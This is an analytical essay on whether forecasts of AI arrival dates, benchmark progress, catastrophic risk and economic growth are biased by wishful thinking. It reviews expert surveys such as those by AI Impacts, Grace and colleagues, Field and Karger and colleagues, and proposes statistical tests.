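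A model that can explain both underreaction and overreaction is harder to refute, especially if a researcher infers from the result how much analysts had to lose by being wrong. Someone who found overreaction could always say that the analysts must have had little to lose. Banerjee and colleagues inferred this from the horizon, the analyst's experience and how easily others can verify the information, rather than measuring it directly. Some of these choices are debatable. A senior analyst might have more reputation to lose than a junior one, in which case the prediction about experience would reverse.

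The model implies that the consensus coefficient must always be higher than the individual one, because averaging removes individual analysts' random errors. It is higher in the main sample but lower in all four comparisons by horizon. For capital spending three or more years ahead, the coefficient is −0.329 for the consensus and −0.105 for individuals. The discrepancy may arise because the researchers adjusted for differences between companies in one calculation and between analysts in the other, but it needs an explanation.

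Banerjee and colleagues argue that rival theories can each explain only part of the pattern. Staying close to the consensus produces underreaction, while giving too much weight to striking news produces overreaction. But both could operate at once, the first mainly in earnings forecasts and the second in capital spending forecasts, even if analysts had no wish to feel accurate. A more convincing test would be an experiment in which a brokerage paid a random half of its analysts for accurate forecasts of capital spending. The model predicts that those analysts would overreact less.

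The table summarises the rival explanations and how to check them.

| Explanation | Why forecasts look wishful | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hopeful people join the field | Gap exists before they have a stake | Forecasts before and after joining |
| Strategic forecast | Stating a high number pays | Private belief is lower | Confidential forecasts, large accuracy payments, personal investments |
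| Differing causal models | Supporters of a policy expect it to work | Same disagreement where nobody has a stake | Same policy in another country |
| Private information | Insiders have seen good news | High forecasts prove accurate | Outcomes, or a neutral expert who sees the evidence |
| Control | Wanting success leads to effort | Optimism only about what the expert can influence | Forecasts for a rival company |
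| Unequal costs of error | Missing a success costs more than a false hope | Forecasts rise with the cost of a miss, even for dreaded events | A value of w stated in advance |
| Wish to be accurate | Forecasters trust good news too much | Equal overreaction to bad news | Separate results for good and bad news |

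## Testing forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Most forecasts of when AI will match people at every task are for dates that have not yet arrived, so researchers have had to look for wishful thinking in them without comparing them to outcomes. The oldest suspicion is that forecasters hope AI will save them from dying. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people who look forward to a life-changing technology predict that it will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

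Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau Law in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts that Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers. She plotted the predicted dates against the years in which the predictors would turn 70, and the two matched in every case. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

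### Two checks of the Maes–Garreau law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database with 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of them. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. An earlier count that kept only 37 predictions found 6 (16%) in that window.

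If predictions were spread evenly across the 60 years centred on the predictor's expected death, about 17% would fall within five years of it by chance. So finding 22% of 55 predictions in that range is no sign that they cluster around that date.

AI Impacts also used the same database to measure the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, so the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017.

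Together, the checks rule out a strong form of the law, in which most people set the date by their own life expectancy, but they could easily miss a weaker influence. Suppose each person's predicted wait is four-fifths the wait she infers from the evidence and one-fifth the time she expects to live. If the standard deviation is 20 years for the evidence-based waits and 15 years for people's ages, the correlation between age and predicted wait would be only about −0.18. With 55 predictions, an analyst would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting that correlation.

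The checks also cover only the wish to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI. AI Impacts points out that uploading might directly save someone from death, while human-level AI might not, so the law could hold for predictions of uploading but not for predictions of human-level AI. A researcher who wants AI for the money, the fame or the satisfaction of seeing it work may want it as much at 30 as at 70. That wish would shorten predicted waits at every age without creating a correlation with age.

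Armstrong and Sotala's paper contains an error, but it doesn't affect either check. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The label "expert authority" meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, not that an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was a mistake.

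### Do people who expect good AI expect it sooner?

AI Impacts suggested a broader test, checking whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) includes this comparison in its analysis of a 2019 survey. AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. They also gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects on humanity, scored from −2 ("extremely bad") to +2 ("extremely good"). Each researcher's expected value is the average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities they gave.

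Among 289 researchers, the expected value had almost no relation to the predicted wait. Its coefficient on the logarithm of the wait was −0.028 (standard error 0.123). If the unit is one step on the five-point scale, a researcher who expected an outcome one step better predicted a wait about 3% shorter, such as 39 years instead of 40. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% shorter to 24% longer, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear relation between the predicted wait and the years since a researcher's first degree, which also counts against the Maes–Garreau law.

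Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, had earlier polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. They calculated correlations between all the answers and corrected for the number of comparisons. The only link between dates and consequences that remained significant was that people who gave later dates thought neutral consequences more likely (a correlation of 0.8). With so few respondents, a correlation had to be above about 0.55 to be significant, so the poll could have missed a fairly strong tendency to expect good AI sooner.

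Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because the expected value is a second forecast, not a rating of desirability. Someone optimistic about technology may expect AI to arrive early and be beneficial without basing either belief on a wish. The opposite pattern could hide wishful thinking. A researcher who expects AI in 2080 may think society will have time to prepare, and so expect better results than a colleague who expects it in 2030.

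Later surveys make a better test possible. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* both link to the anonymised responses. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Select the researchers who gave both a date for high-level machine intelligence and probabilities for its long-run effects. In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave dates, but the surveys assign many questions at random, so fewer will have answered both.
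2. Find the wait until each researcher gives a 50% chance, and take its logarithm. A change from 40 years to 20 then counts as much as one from 10 to 5.
3. Estimate how the wait varies with the expected value, while controlling for the wording of the question, years in the field and where the researcher studied. In three surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than those with degrees from North America. If they also view AI more favourably, their background could create a link by itself.
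4. Repeat the analysis with dates for tasks that few people have strong feelings about, such as folding laundry or winning at the video game Angry Birds. If researchers who expect good AI give earlier dates for these tasks too, they probably just believe that progress is fast.

The last step may matter little. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between researchers' dates for human-level AI and their dates for such milestones, so researchers who expect one early don't generally expect the other early. With 1,000 researchers, the standard error would fall to about 0.066, and the analyst would have a good chance of detecting a wait 17% shorter for each step up in expected value.

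The 2023 survey's question about the preferred speed of progress is also worth trying because it comes closer to measuring what researchers want, although their answers depend partly on when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

### How the wording moves the date

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the wording of the question made much more difference to forecasts than how good or bad researchers expected human-level AI to be. They asked some researchers how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others in how many years it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Those asked for the number of years gave waits about 43% shorter (coefficient −0.570). The paper's text says 57% shorter, but e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the waits were 57% as long. Expecting an "extremely good" rather than an "extremely bad" outcome corresponded to a wait only about 11% shorter, although that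 estimate is very uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues caution that none of their significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons, but the wording effect has appeared repeatedly. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers asked to name the years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, while forecasts from those asked for probabilities at fixed years reached 50% only at 34 years. AI Impacts (2017) reports the same shift among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so the effect doesn't require a professional stake in AI.

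The wording of the event matters even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, though the answers should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. In the next survey, according to Portfolio, the two dates were 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. The question about occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and didn't tell respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

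A critic who calls the 2047 forecast wishful thinking has to explain why researchers from the same population, presumably with the same hopes, also gave a forecast of 2116. An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing the forecasts of hopeful and fearful researchers who answered the same version of the question.

### Who makes the forecasts, and who pays for them

Some AI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that their median prediction in the 2012 database is about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. After Grace found the labelling error, Armstrong compared the groups again, with the warning that the data were very sparse:

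| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts thinks much of this is a selection effect, because people who already believe human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to make a career of working on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also lists over-representation of optimists as a weakness of expert surveys.

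Selection distorts an average only if the hopeful group contributes more than its share of predictions. In the database, 13 of the statements made since 2000 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. Suppose that one AI researcher in 21 works on AGI, and that AGI researchers typically predict 2035 and the others 2055. The average across all researchers would then be 2054, but the average of those 29 statements would be 2046, eight years earlier, even if no one's wishes had influenced their forecast.

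AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about the subject or because of wishful thinking, and AI Impacts can't rule out either explanation. To tell them apart, an analyst would need forecasts from before and after these researchers joined the field, as with the fusion engineers.

Forecasters are also accused of choosing near dates to attract funding, which would make their forecasts strategic. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union later put hundreds of millions of euros into the Human Brain Project, which he founded, but 2019 passed without such a simulation. The case shows that an ambitious date need not put funders off, but not that the date won the money or that Markram disbelieved it.

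Defenders of early dates reply that incentives can bias forecasts either way. In the late 2010s, several of the best-known AI researchers said that human-level AI was far away, and some of their colleagues feared that hype would lead to another funding collapse. A company can also raise money by promising profitable AI products while dismissing AGI as remote, which avoids awkward questions about safety. Charities and academics may attract more support by warning that a danger is close. So an analyst can't infer the direction of a bias from someone's need for funding alone.

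Anonymous surveys offer a partial check on whether funding incentives bias forecasts, since respondents gain no funding from their answers. *Portfolio* reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, while those surveyed in late 2024 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Funding incentives can't easily explain that change, although researchers may come to believe what they tell funders.

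The same fall in the surveys' predicted wait, from 45 years to 18, counts against an old joke that AI is always about 20 years away, near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove her wrong before she retires. If the joke were true of the surveys, the wait should have stayed about the same. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of their 95 dates lay 16 to 25 years ahead, which they considered weak evidence for the joke. Since 18 years is within that range, the next few surveys will be a better test. If the wait stops shrinking there, the joke will look more plausible.

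### AI forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked, and they show the danger of scoring only the events that have happened. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, but Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. They expected AI to beat top poker players by mid-2021, which it did in July 2019. Judged by these two milestones alone, the researchers were too pessimistic.

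But when Zhang and colleagues counted all the milestones in that survey, the forecasts implied that about four would happen by the start of 2022, and only two had. One that hadn't was outperforming the best human players at Angry Birds, which the forecasts gave a 50% chance of happening by 2020. The researchers surveyed were therefore slightly too optimistic, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The results don't fit forecasts shaped by a strong wish for either fast or slow progress.

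More recent forecasts of scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, a score the median expert hadn't expected until the end of 2030. A reader's comment on the article notes that 33% was only 5 of 15 problems, so luck may have contributed. But the institute reports that experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

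Where the experts and superforecasters in the institute's survey disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress, but even the median expert predicted too little on the programming problems. Since many of the experts stand to gain from AI, an analyst who judged them against the superforecasters might conclude that they were wishful. The median expert's error on the programming problems would fit a wish for slow progress, if the experts had one, but it would also fit ordinary caution about a fast-moving field.

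Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The last column of this table gives a wish that would push the median forecast in the direction it was wrong.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Wish that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench score) | 1.1 | 1.13 | None needed |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Fast progress |
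| Hacking tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Slow progress |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Slow progress |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | None needed |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Slow commercial growth |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | More public concern |

OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", and it did. A single event can't show that 30% was too low, but if it was, the error would be consistent with the forecasters wishing to avoid that danger.

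Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and most took the risk of catastrophe seriously. If they dreaded rapid progress, wishful thinking could explain why they underestimated hacking ability and revenue. They might also have hoped that the public would share their concern. But the survey included no question about what they wanted, and anyone who knows the error can easily invent a wish to explain it.

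Some forecasters gave reasons that suggest simpler explanations. Several thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and started from the survey's outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. The errors also aren't independent, since one year of unusually rapid progress could make several forecasts too low at once.

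Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). So these results don't show that people with early dates were too optimistic, at least about the following year.

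### Leaders who ask for slower progress

Financial stakes can be a poor substitute for ratings of what forecasters want, as the leaders of AI companies show. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model might mark the start of the AGI era. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was open to slowing development. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, publicly called for a slower pace and that Altman agreed with him.

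These men all stand to gain if AI advances quickly, but Altman's and Amodei's statements suggest that those two may not want AGI to arrive early. An analyst who looked only at their stakes would miss that possibility. The statements aren't conclusive, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect a leading company from its rivals, and calling for one may please regulators. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects that the companies could stop on their own. Stopping would be stronger evidence of what their leaders want, but a leader who sincerely prefers slower progress might still refuse to stop alone if he thought less careful competitors would take over.

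A financial stake in AI can even give someone a reason to emphasise its dangers, since warnings about a powerful product may also advertise it. SMARTmania reports that when marketing came up in an interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Asking forecasters to rate desirability separately for the world and for themselves would make these mixed motives easier to handle. Suppose a chief executive rates early arrival −2 for the world and +3 for himself. Suppose also that each positive point raises his log-odds of arrival by 2035 by 0.3, and each negative point lowers them by 0.3. His concern for the world then lowers his log-odds by 0.6, and his personal interest raises them by 0.9. If the evidence supports 40%, he will say about 47%. If his personal rating were +1, he would say about 33%, even if he owned the same shares.

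## Testing forecasts of AI's benefits and harms

The main test for wishful thinking works better on forecasts of AI's effects than on forecasts of its arrival date, because experts welcome some effects and dread others. For example, a researcher may hope that AI will cure diseases but fear that governments will use it for mass surveillance.

### Seventy-one possible developments

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales. One scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen". On another, people rated how positive or negative the development would be if it came true, which is close to a desirability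 rating because it sets likelihood aside. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

The likelihood and value ratings had a correlation of 0.39 among experts and 0.04 among the public. It would be easy to conclude that experts expect the developments they like and the public doesn't, especially as the table's caption says that the correlations are across the 71 topics. But the 95% confidence interval for the experts runs from 0.23 to 0.54, which is right for a correlation of 0.39 across 119 people. Across 71 developments, it would run from 0.18 to 0.57. The public's interval, −0.02 to 0.10, likewise fits 1,100 people and is far too narrow for 71 developments. An appendix gives the correlations that really are across developments:

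| Correlation between likelihood and value | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Across people | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Across developments | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The correlation across people means that experts who rated their developments more favorably also rated them as more likely. Wishful thinking would produce this, but so would a belief that AI is both powerful and well designed. Chance contributes too, because each expert rated a different set of 15 developments. An expert who happened to get medical diagnosis and better health would tend to rate them as both good and likely, whatever her hopes.

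The correlation across developments means that experts as a group tended to give higher likelihoods to the developments they liked better. Those developments may really be more likely. The correlation is also far from perfect. Of the 71 developments, experts gave misuse by criminals the lowest value rating (−92.1) and the highest likelihood rating (+90.5).

The public's low correlations don't show that its forecasts were free of wishful thinking. People who saw more benefit in AI rated the developments as more likely (a correlation of 0.14), but so did people who saw more risk (0.21). Perhaps people who think AI is powerful expect both more benefit and more risk. Since benefit raises the value rating and risk lowers it, the two links largely cancel out in an analysis of value alone. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analysed the public's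 answers separately and also found no significant relation between value and likelihood across developments.

### Separating the welcome developments from the dreaded ones

The published averages allow a rough version of the main test, although neither correlation measures a desirability slope. The experts' average value rating was positive for 33 developments and negative for 38. The public's likelihood ratings can serve as a reference for both groups.

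| Developments | Experts' average likelihood | Public's average likelihood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 that experts rated positive | +36.3 | +12.0 | +24.3 |
| 38 that experts rated negative | +14.8 | +13.3 | +1.5 |

Compared with the public, experts considered the developments they liked much more likely, and those they disliked hardly more likely. The public's expectations are too unreliable a reference for this to be good evidence of wishful thinking. Experts may know that AI systems can already help with diagnosis, while many other people don't. The public also rated the developments as worse on average (−19.7, compared with −4.0 for experts), so dislike may have lowered its expectations of useful AI. As with the Democratic and Republican economists, the gap between the groups doesn't show which one is biased.

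Some of the pattern also comes from far-fetched disasters. Experts rated the likelihood of AI destroying humanity at −76.0, while the public rated it at −19.8. Experts used more of the scale in general, so they may have been ruling out what they considered impossible while the public gave a noncommittal answer.

Brauner and colleagues have made the individual answers available, so an analyst could run the main test on each expert and average the differences. That expert's own value ratings would separate the developments they welcome from those they dread. About 25 experts rated each development, so the average of the others' likelihood ratings could serve as the reference. The test would then depend on developments that experts value differently, such as AI teaching students, which pleases one expert and dismays another. If likelihood ratings vary by about 50 points for unrelated reasons,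 and half of the variation in what experts welcome remains after accounting for differences between developments, the analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points on the 200-point scale.

A positive result may not be evidence of wishful thinking. An expert may like the idea of AI teachers because she thinks they would teach well, and expect schools to adopt them for the same reason. The scale also had no neutral option, so the analyst couldn't use forecasts of developments that left experts indifferent. If all the experts share a wish, comparing them with one another can't show whether it biased their forecasts.

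### Good and bad outcomes in the same forecast

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 68.3% were net optimists, who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48.4% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

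Very strong wishful thinking would make it hard for people who dread extinction to give it a 5% chance. Suppose a researcher gives an extremely bad outcome the lowest desirability rating, −3. If her slope is 1, her dread lowers her log-odds by 3, so she will say 5% only if the evidence supports about 51%. Few optimists are likely to have evidence that alarming. If her slope is 0.2, she will say 5% when the evidence supports about 9%. The survey answers therefore make very steep slopes implausible, at least among these optimists, but they fit a slope that nearly halves their estimates of the danger.

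The survey can't narrow this down, because nobody knows what probability the evidence supports. "Net optimist" also refers to a respondent's forecast rather than their wishes. Some of the small probabilities may not mean much, because a respondent who has to divide 100% among several outcomes may put a little on each one just to be safe.

The wording of questions about extinction also affects the answers in a way that wishes can't explain. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. They asked others how likely this is to happen because people can't control advanced AI. The second probability should be no higher, since losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, but the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.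 Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so both groups should have dreaded extinction equally.

Changes over time also depend on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving them at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But when asked directly about AI advances causing extinction, researchers gave almost the same mean in both years, 15.7% and 16.2%. The drop on the first question is therefore weak evidence that researchers were reassuring themselves as the technology came closer.

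### Why dread of extinction can't explain the disagreement

Nearly everyone dreads human extinction, so differences in how much people dread it can't explain much of the disagreement about its probability. If two experts dread it equally and their forecasts are equally sensitive to dread, it may make both forecasts too low, but by the same amount in log-odds.

Unequal slopes don't do much to explain experts' disagreement either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Their forecasts differ by more than 9 in log-odds. If they both rate the catastrophe −3 and have the same evidence and overall level, dread alone would have to account for that gap. LeCun's slope would have to exceed Yampolskiy's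 by more than 3, which is about ten times the slope of the wishful medical researcher who forecast a regulator's decisions.

Other wishes differ more from one expert to another, and these could affect their forecasts in different ways:

- **That one's work is harmless.** Someone who builds AI systems would rather not be endangering her children. This wish should lower her estimate of the risk.
- **That one's work matters.** An engineer may want AI to be powerful, which could raise her forecasts of both very good and very bad outcomes. A safety researcher may want the danger to be real but preventable.
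- **That one's warnings prove right.** Someone who has publicly predicted a disaster would be embarrassed if AI turned out to be safe. Someone who has publicly dismissed the danger has the opposite incentive.

An analyst can test these forecasts by asking for more than one probability of catastrophe. For example, the analyst can ask a safety researcher how likely catastrophe is if nobody works on safety, and how likely it is if many people do. A researcher who wants her work to matter would probably be tempted to raise the first number and lower the second. If she says 30% and 10%, while equally knowledgeable people in other jobs say 20% and 15%, her answers are consistent with wishful thinking. But she may have chosen the job because she already believed safety work reduces the risk that much, so forecasts she made before taking it would help distinguish the two explanations.

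The wish to be proved right is easier to study in forecasts of smaller AI accidents than in forecasts of human extinction, because an expert who correctly predicted extinction would not survive to benefit from it. An expert who correctly predicted that an AI system would cause $1 billion of damage by 2030 would look perceptive and could enjoy the recognition. Researchers will also be able to check such forecasts once 2030 has passed.

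### Accusing both sides of motivated reasoning

People on each side of the argument about AI risk accuse the other of motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning toward a conclusion they want. Those who are worried say that people who earn their living from AI have a financial motive not to think it dangerous. Those who are unworried say that believing in a coming catastrophe makes a person's work seem heroic and attracts attention and donations. Either accusation may be true of some people, but a critic can find a motive for almost any forecast.

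| | Gives catastrophe a 2% chance | Gives catastrophe a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at an AI company | Wants her work to be harmless | Wants her work to seem powerful |
| Safety researcher | Wants to believe her work is succeeding | Wants her work to be needed |

A critic who chooses a motive after seeing the forecast can always find one that would explain it, which is as circular as inferring the wish from the forecast. If a theory makes forecasts of 2% and 30% equally likely, neither forecast is evidence for the theory.

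A critic who suspects wishful thinking can make the accusation testable by predicting beforehand which way it will bias the forecasts. She might predict that company researchers will give lower probabilities of harm from AI than academics with similar training, because they want their work to be harmless. If they give higher ones, she should drop that explanation and not switch to saying that they want to seem powerful. She could also measure how distressed company researchers would be to learn that their work was dangerous. If she is right, the most distressed should give the lowest probabilities.

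### Familiarity with safety research

Field's rival explanation for the disagreement is that many AI experts are unconcerned because they don't know the research on AI safety. The survey collected answers from 111 people with machine learning experience, about 10% of those contacted. Respondents rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

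One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who claimed to know it at least fairly well.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Another concept was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

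Familiarity with AI safety terms explains little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. It's also unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Some of the correlation may come from a handful of safety researchers, who tend to be both worried and familiar with the terms. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the research.

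The survey included an experiment that could have supported the explanation. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article about AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. This suggests that one good article isn't enough to change unconcerned experts' minds, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

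Some AI researchers think instead that ignorance makes people more worried about AI. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field's results give this view a little support, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. Ignorance, like wishful thinking, can therefore be used to explain either opinion. But it is easier to measure than a hidden motive, and an analyst can compare people who know both subjects equally well. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher estimates of them. This fits Field's explanation, although worry may have led those researchers to think about the risks.

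Differences between professions could reflect either wishes or knowledge. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. A critic of the AI industry would expect this order, but Field's figures imply that only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers answered. The gap between industry and academics could easily be due to chance. The gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to be due to chance, but people probably become safety researchers because they are worried about such risks.

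Field also asked when "we should build AGI", with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon were more inclined to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4) than those who never wanted it (1.8). Wishful thinking could produce this difference, since people eager for AGI have reason to hope it is easy to control. But the forecast could also shape the wish, since people who think AGI is uncontrollable have an excellent reason not to want it. The earlier question about the preferred speed of progress has the same problem.

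A better question would be "If AGI were certain to be safe, how soon would you want it?" An expert's answer should depend much less on how dangerous she thinks AGI is. If the experts who are most eager for safe AGI also give the lowest probabilities of catastrophe, it is harder to argue that they want AGI because they think the danger is low. A broader faith in technology may still explain both their enthusiasm and their lack of fear, so the analyst would want to ask about other technologies too.

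### Comparing growth forecasts by stake

Forecasts of economic growth allow a more direct comparison between people with different stakes in AI, because they can all forecast the same number. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of the US economy from economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents were given three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario, then forecast the economy both without assuming any scenario and under each one.

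This design separates two ways a stake could affect a growth forecast. An AI company's employee might exaggerate how capable AI will become, or how much growth a given level of capability will produce. A forecast of growth alone would mix the two.

There is little sign of the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports the average probability that each group gave to moderate or rapid progress by 2030:

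| Group | Number of people | Moderate or rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% |
| General public | 401 | 59% |

The AI experts' forecast was only one percentage point higher than that of the economists, who presumably have less to gain from rapid progress. It was seven points higher than the superforecasters' forecast. That larger gap could reflect the AI experts' better knowledge, their wishful thinking or the superforecasters' caution. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before.

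The groups differed more on what AI would do for growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2050, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year even with rapid progress. The article attributes the AI experts' optimism partly to "talking your own book", or promoting what they have invested in. Different views of how capable AI will be can't easily explain this gap, since all the groups were considering the same scenario.

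The gap still doesn't show that the stake caused the optimism, because industry specialists also differ from economists in their training, in what they know about AI and in having chosen to work on it. The economists' written reasons included the decades that earlier technologies such as electricity took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles, and an expert could hold either view without wanting it to be true.

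Karger and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them, so where a person works is a poor predictor of her forecast. This limits how much of the disagreement a shared professional interest could explain, although individuals within a group may have different wishes. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

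Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs, and says that they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. For example, the economists Moll and Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving very rapidly, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable forecast. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15%, but Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. Amodei and the people who built the model work for the same company, so an interest in its success doesn't determine which growth rate someone forecasts.

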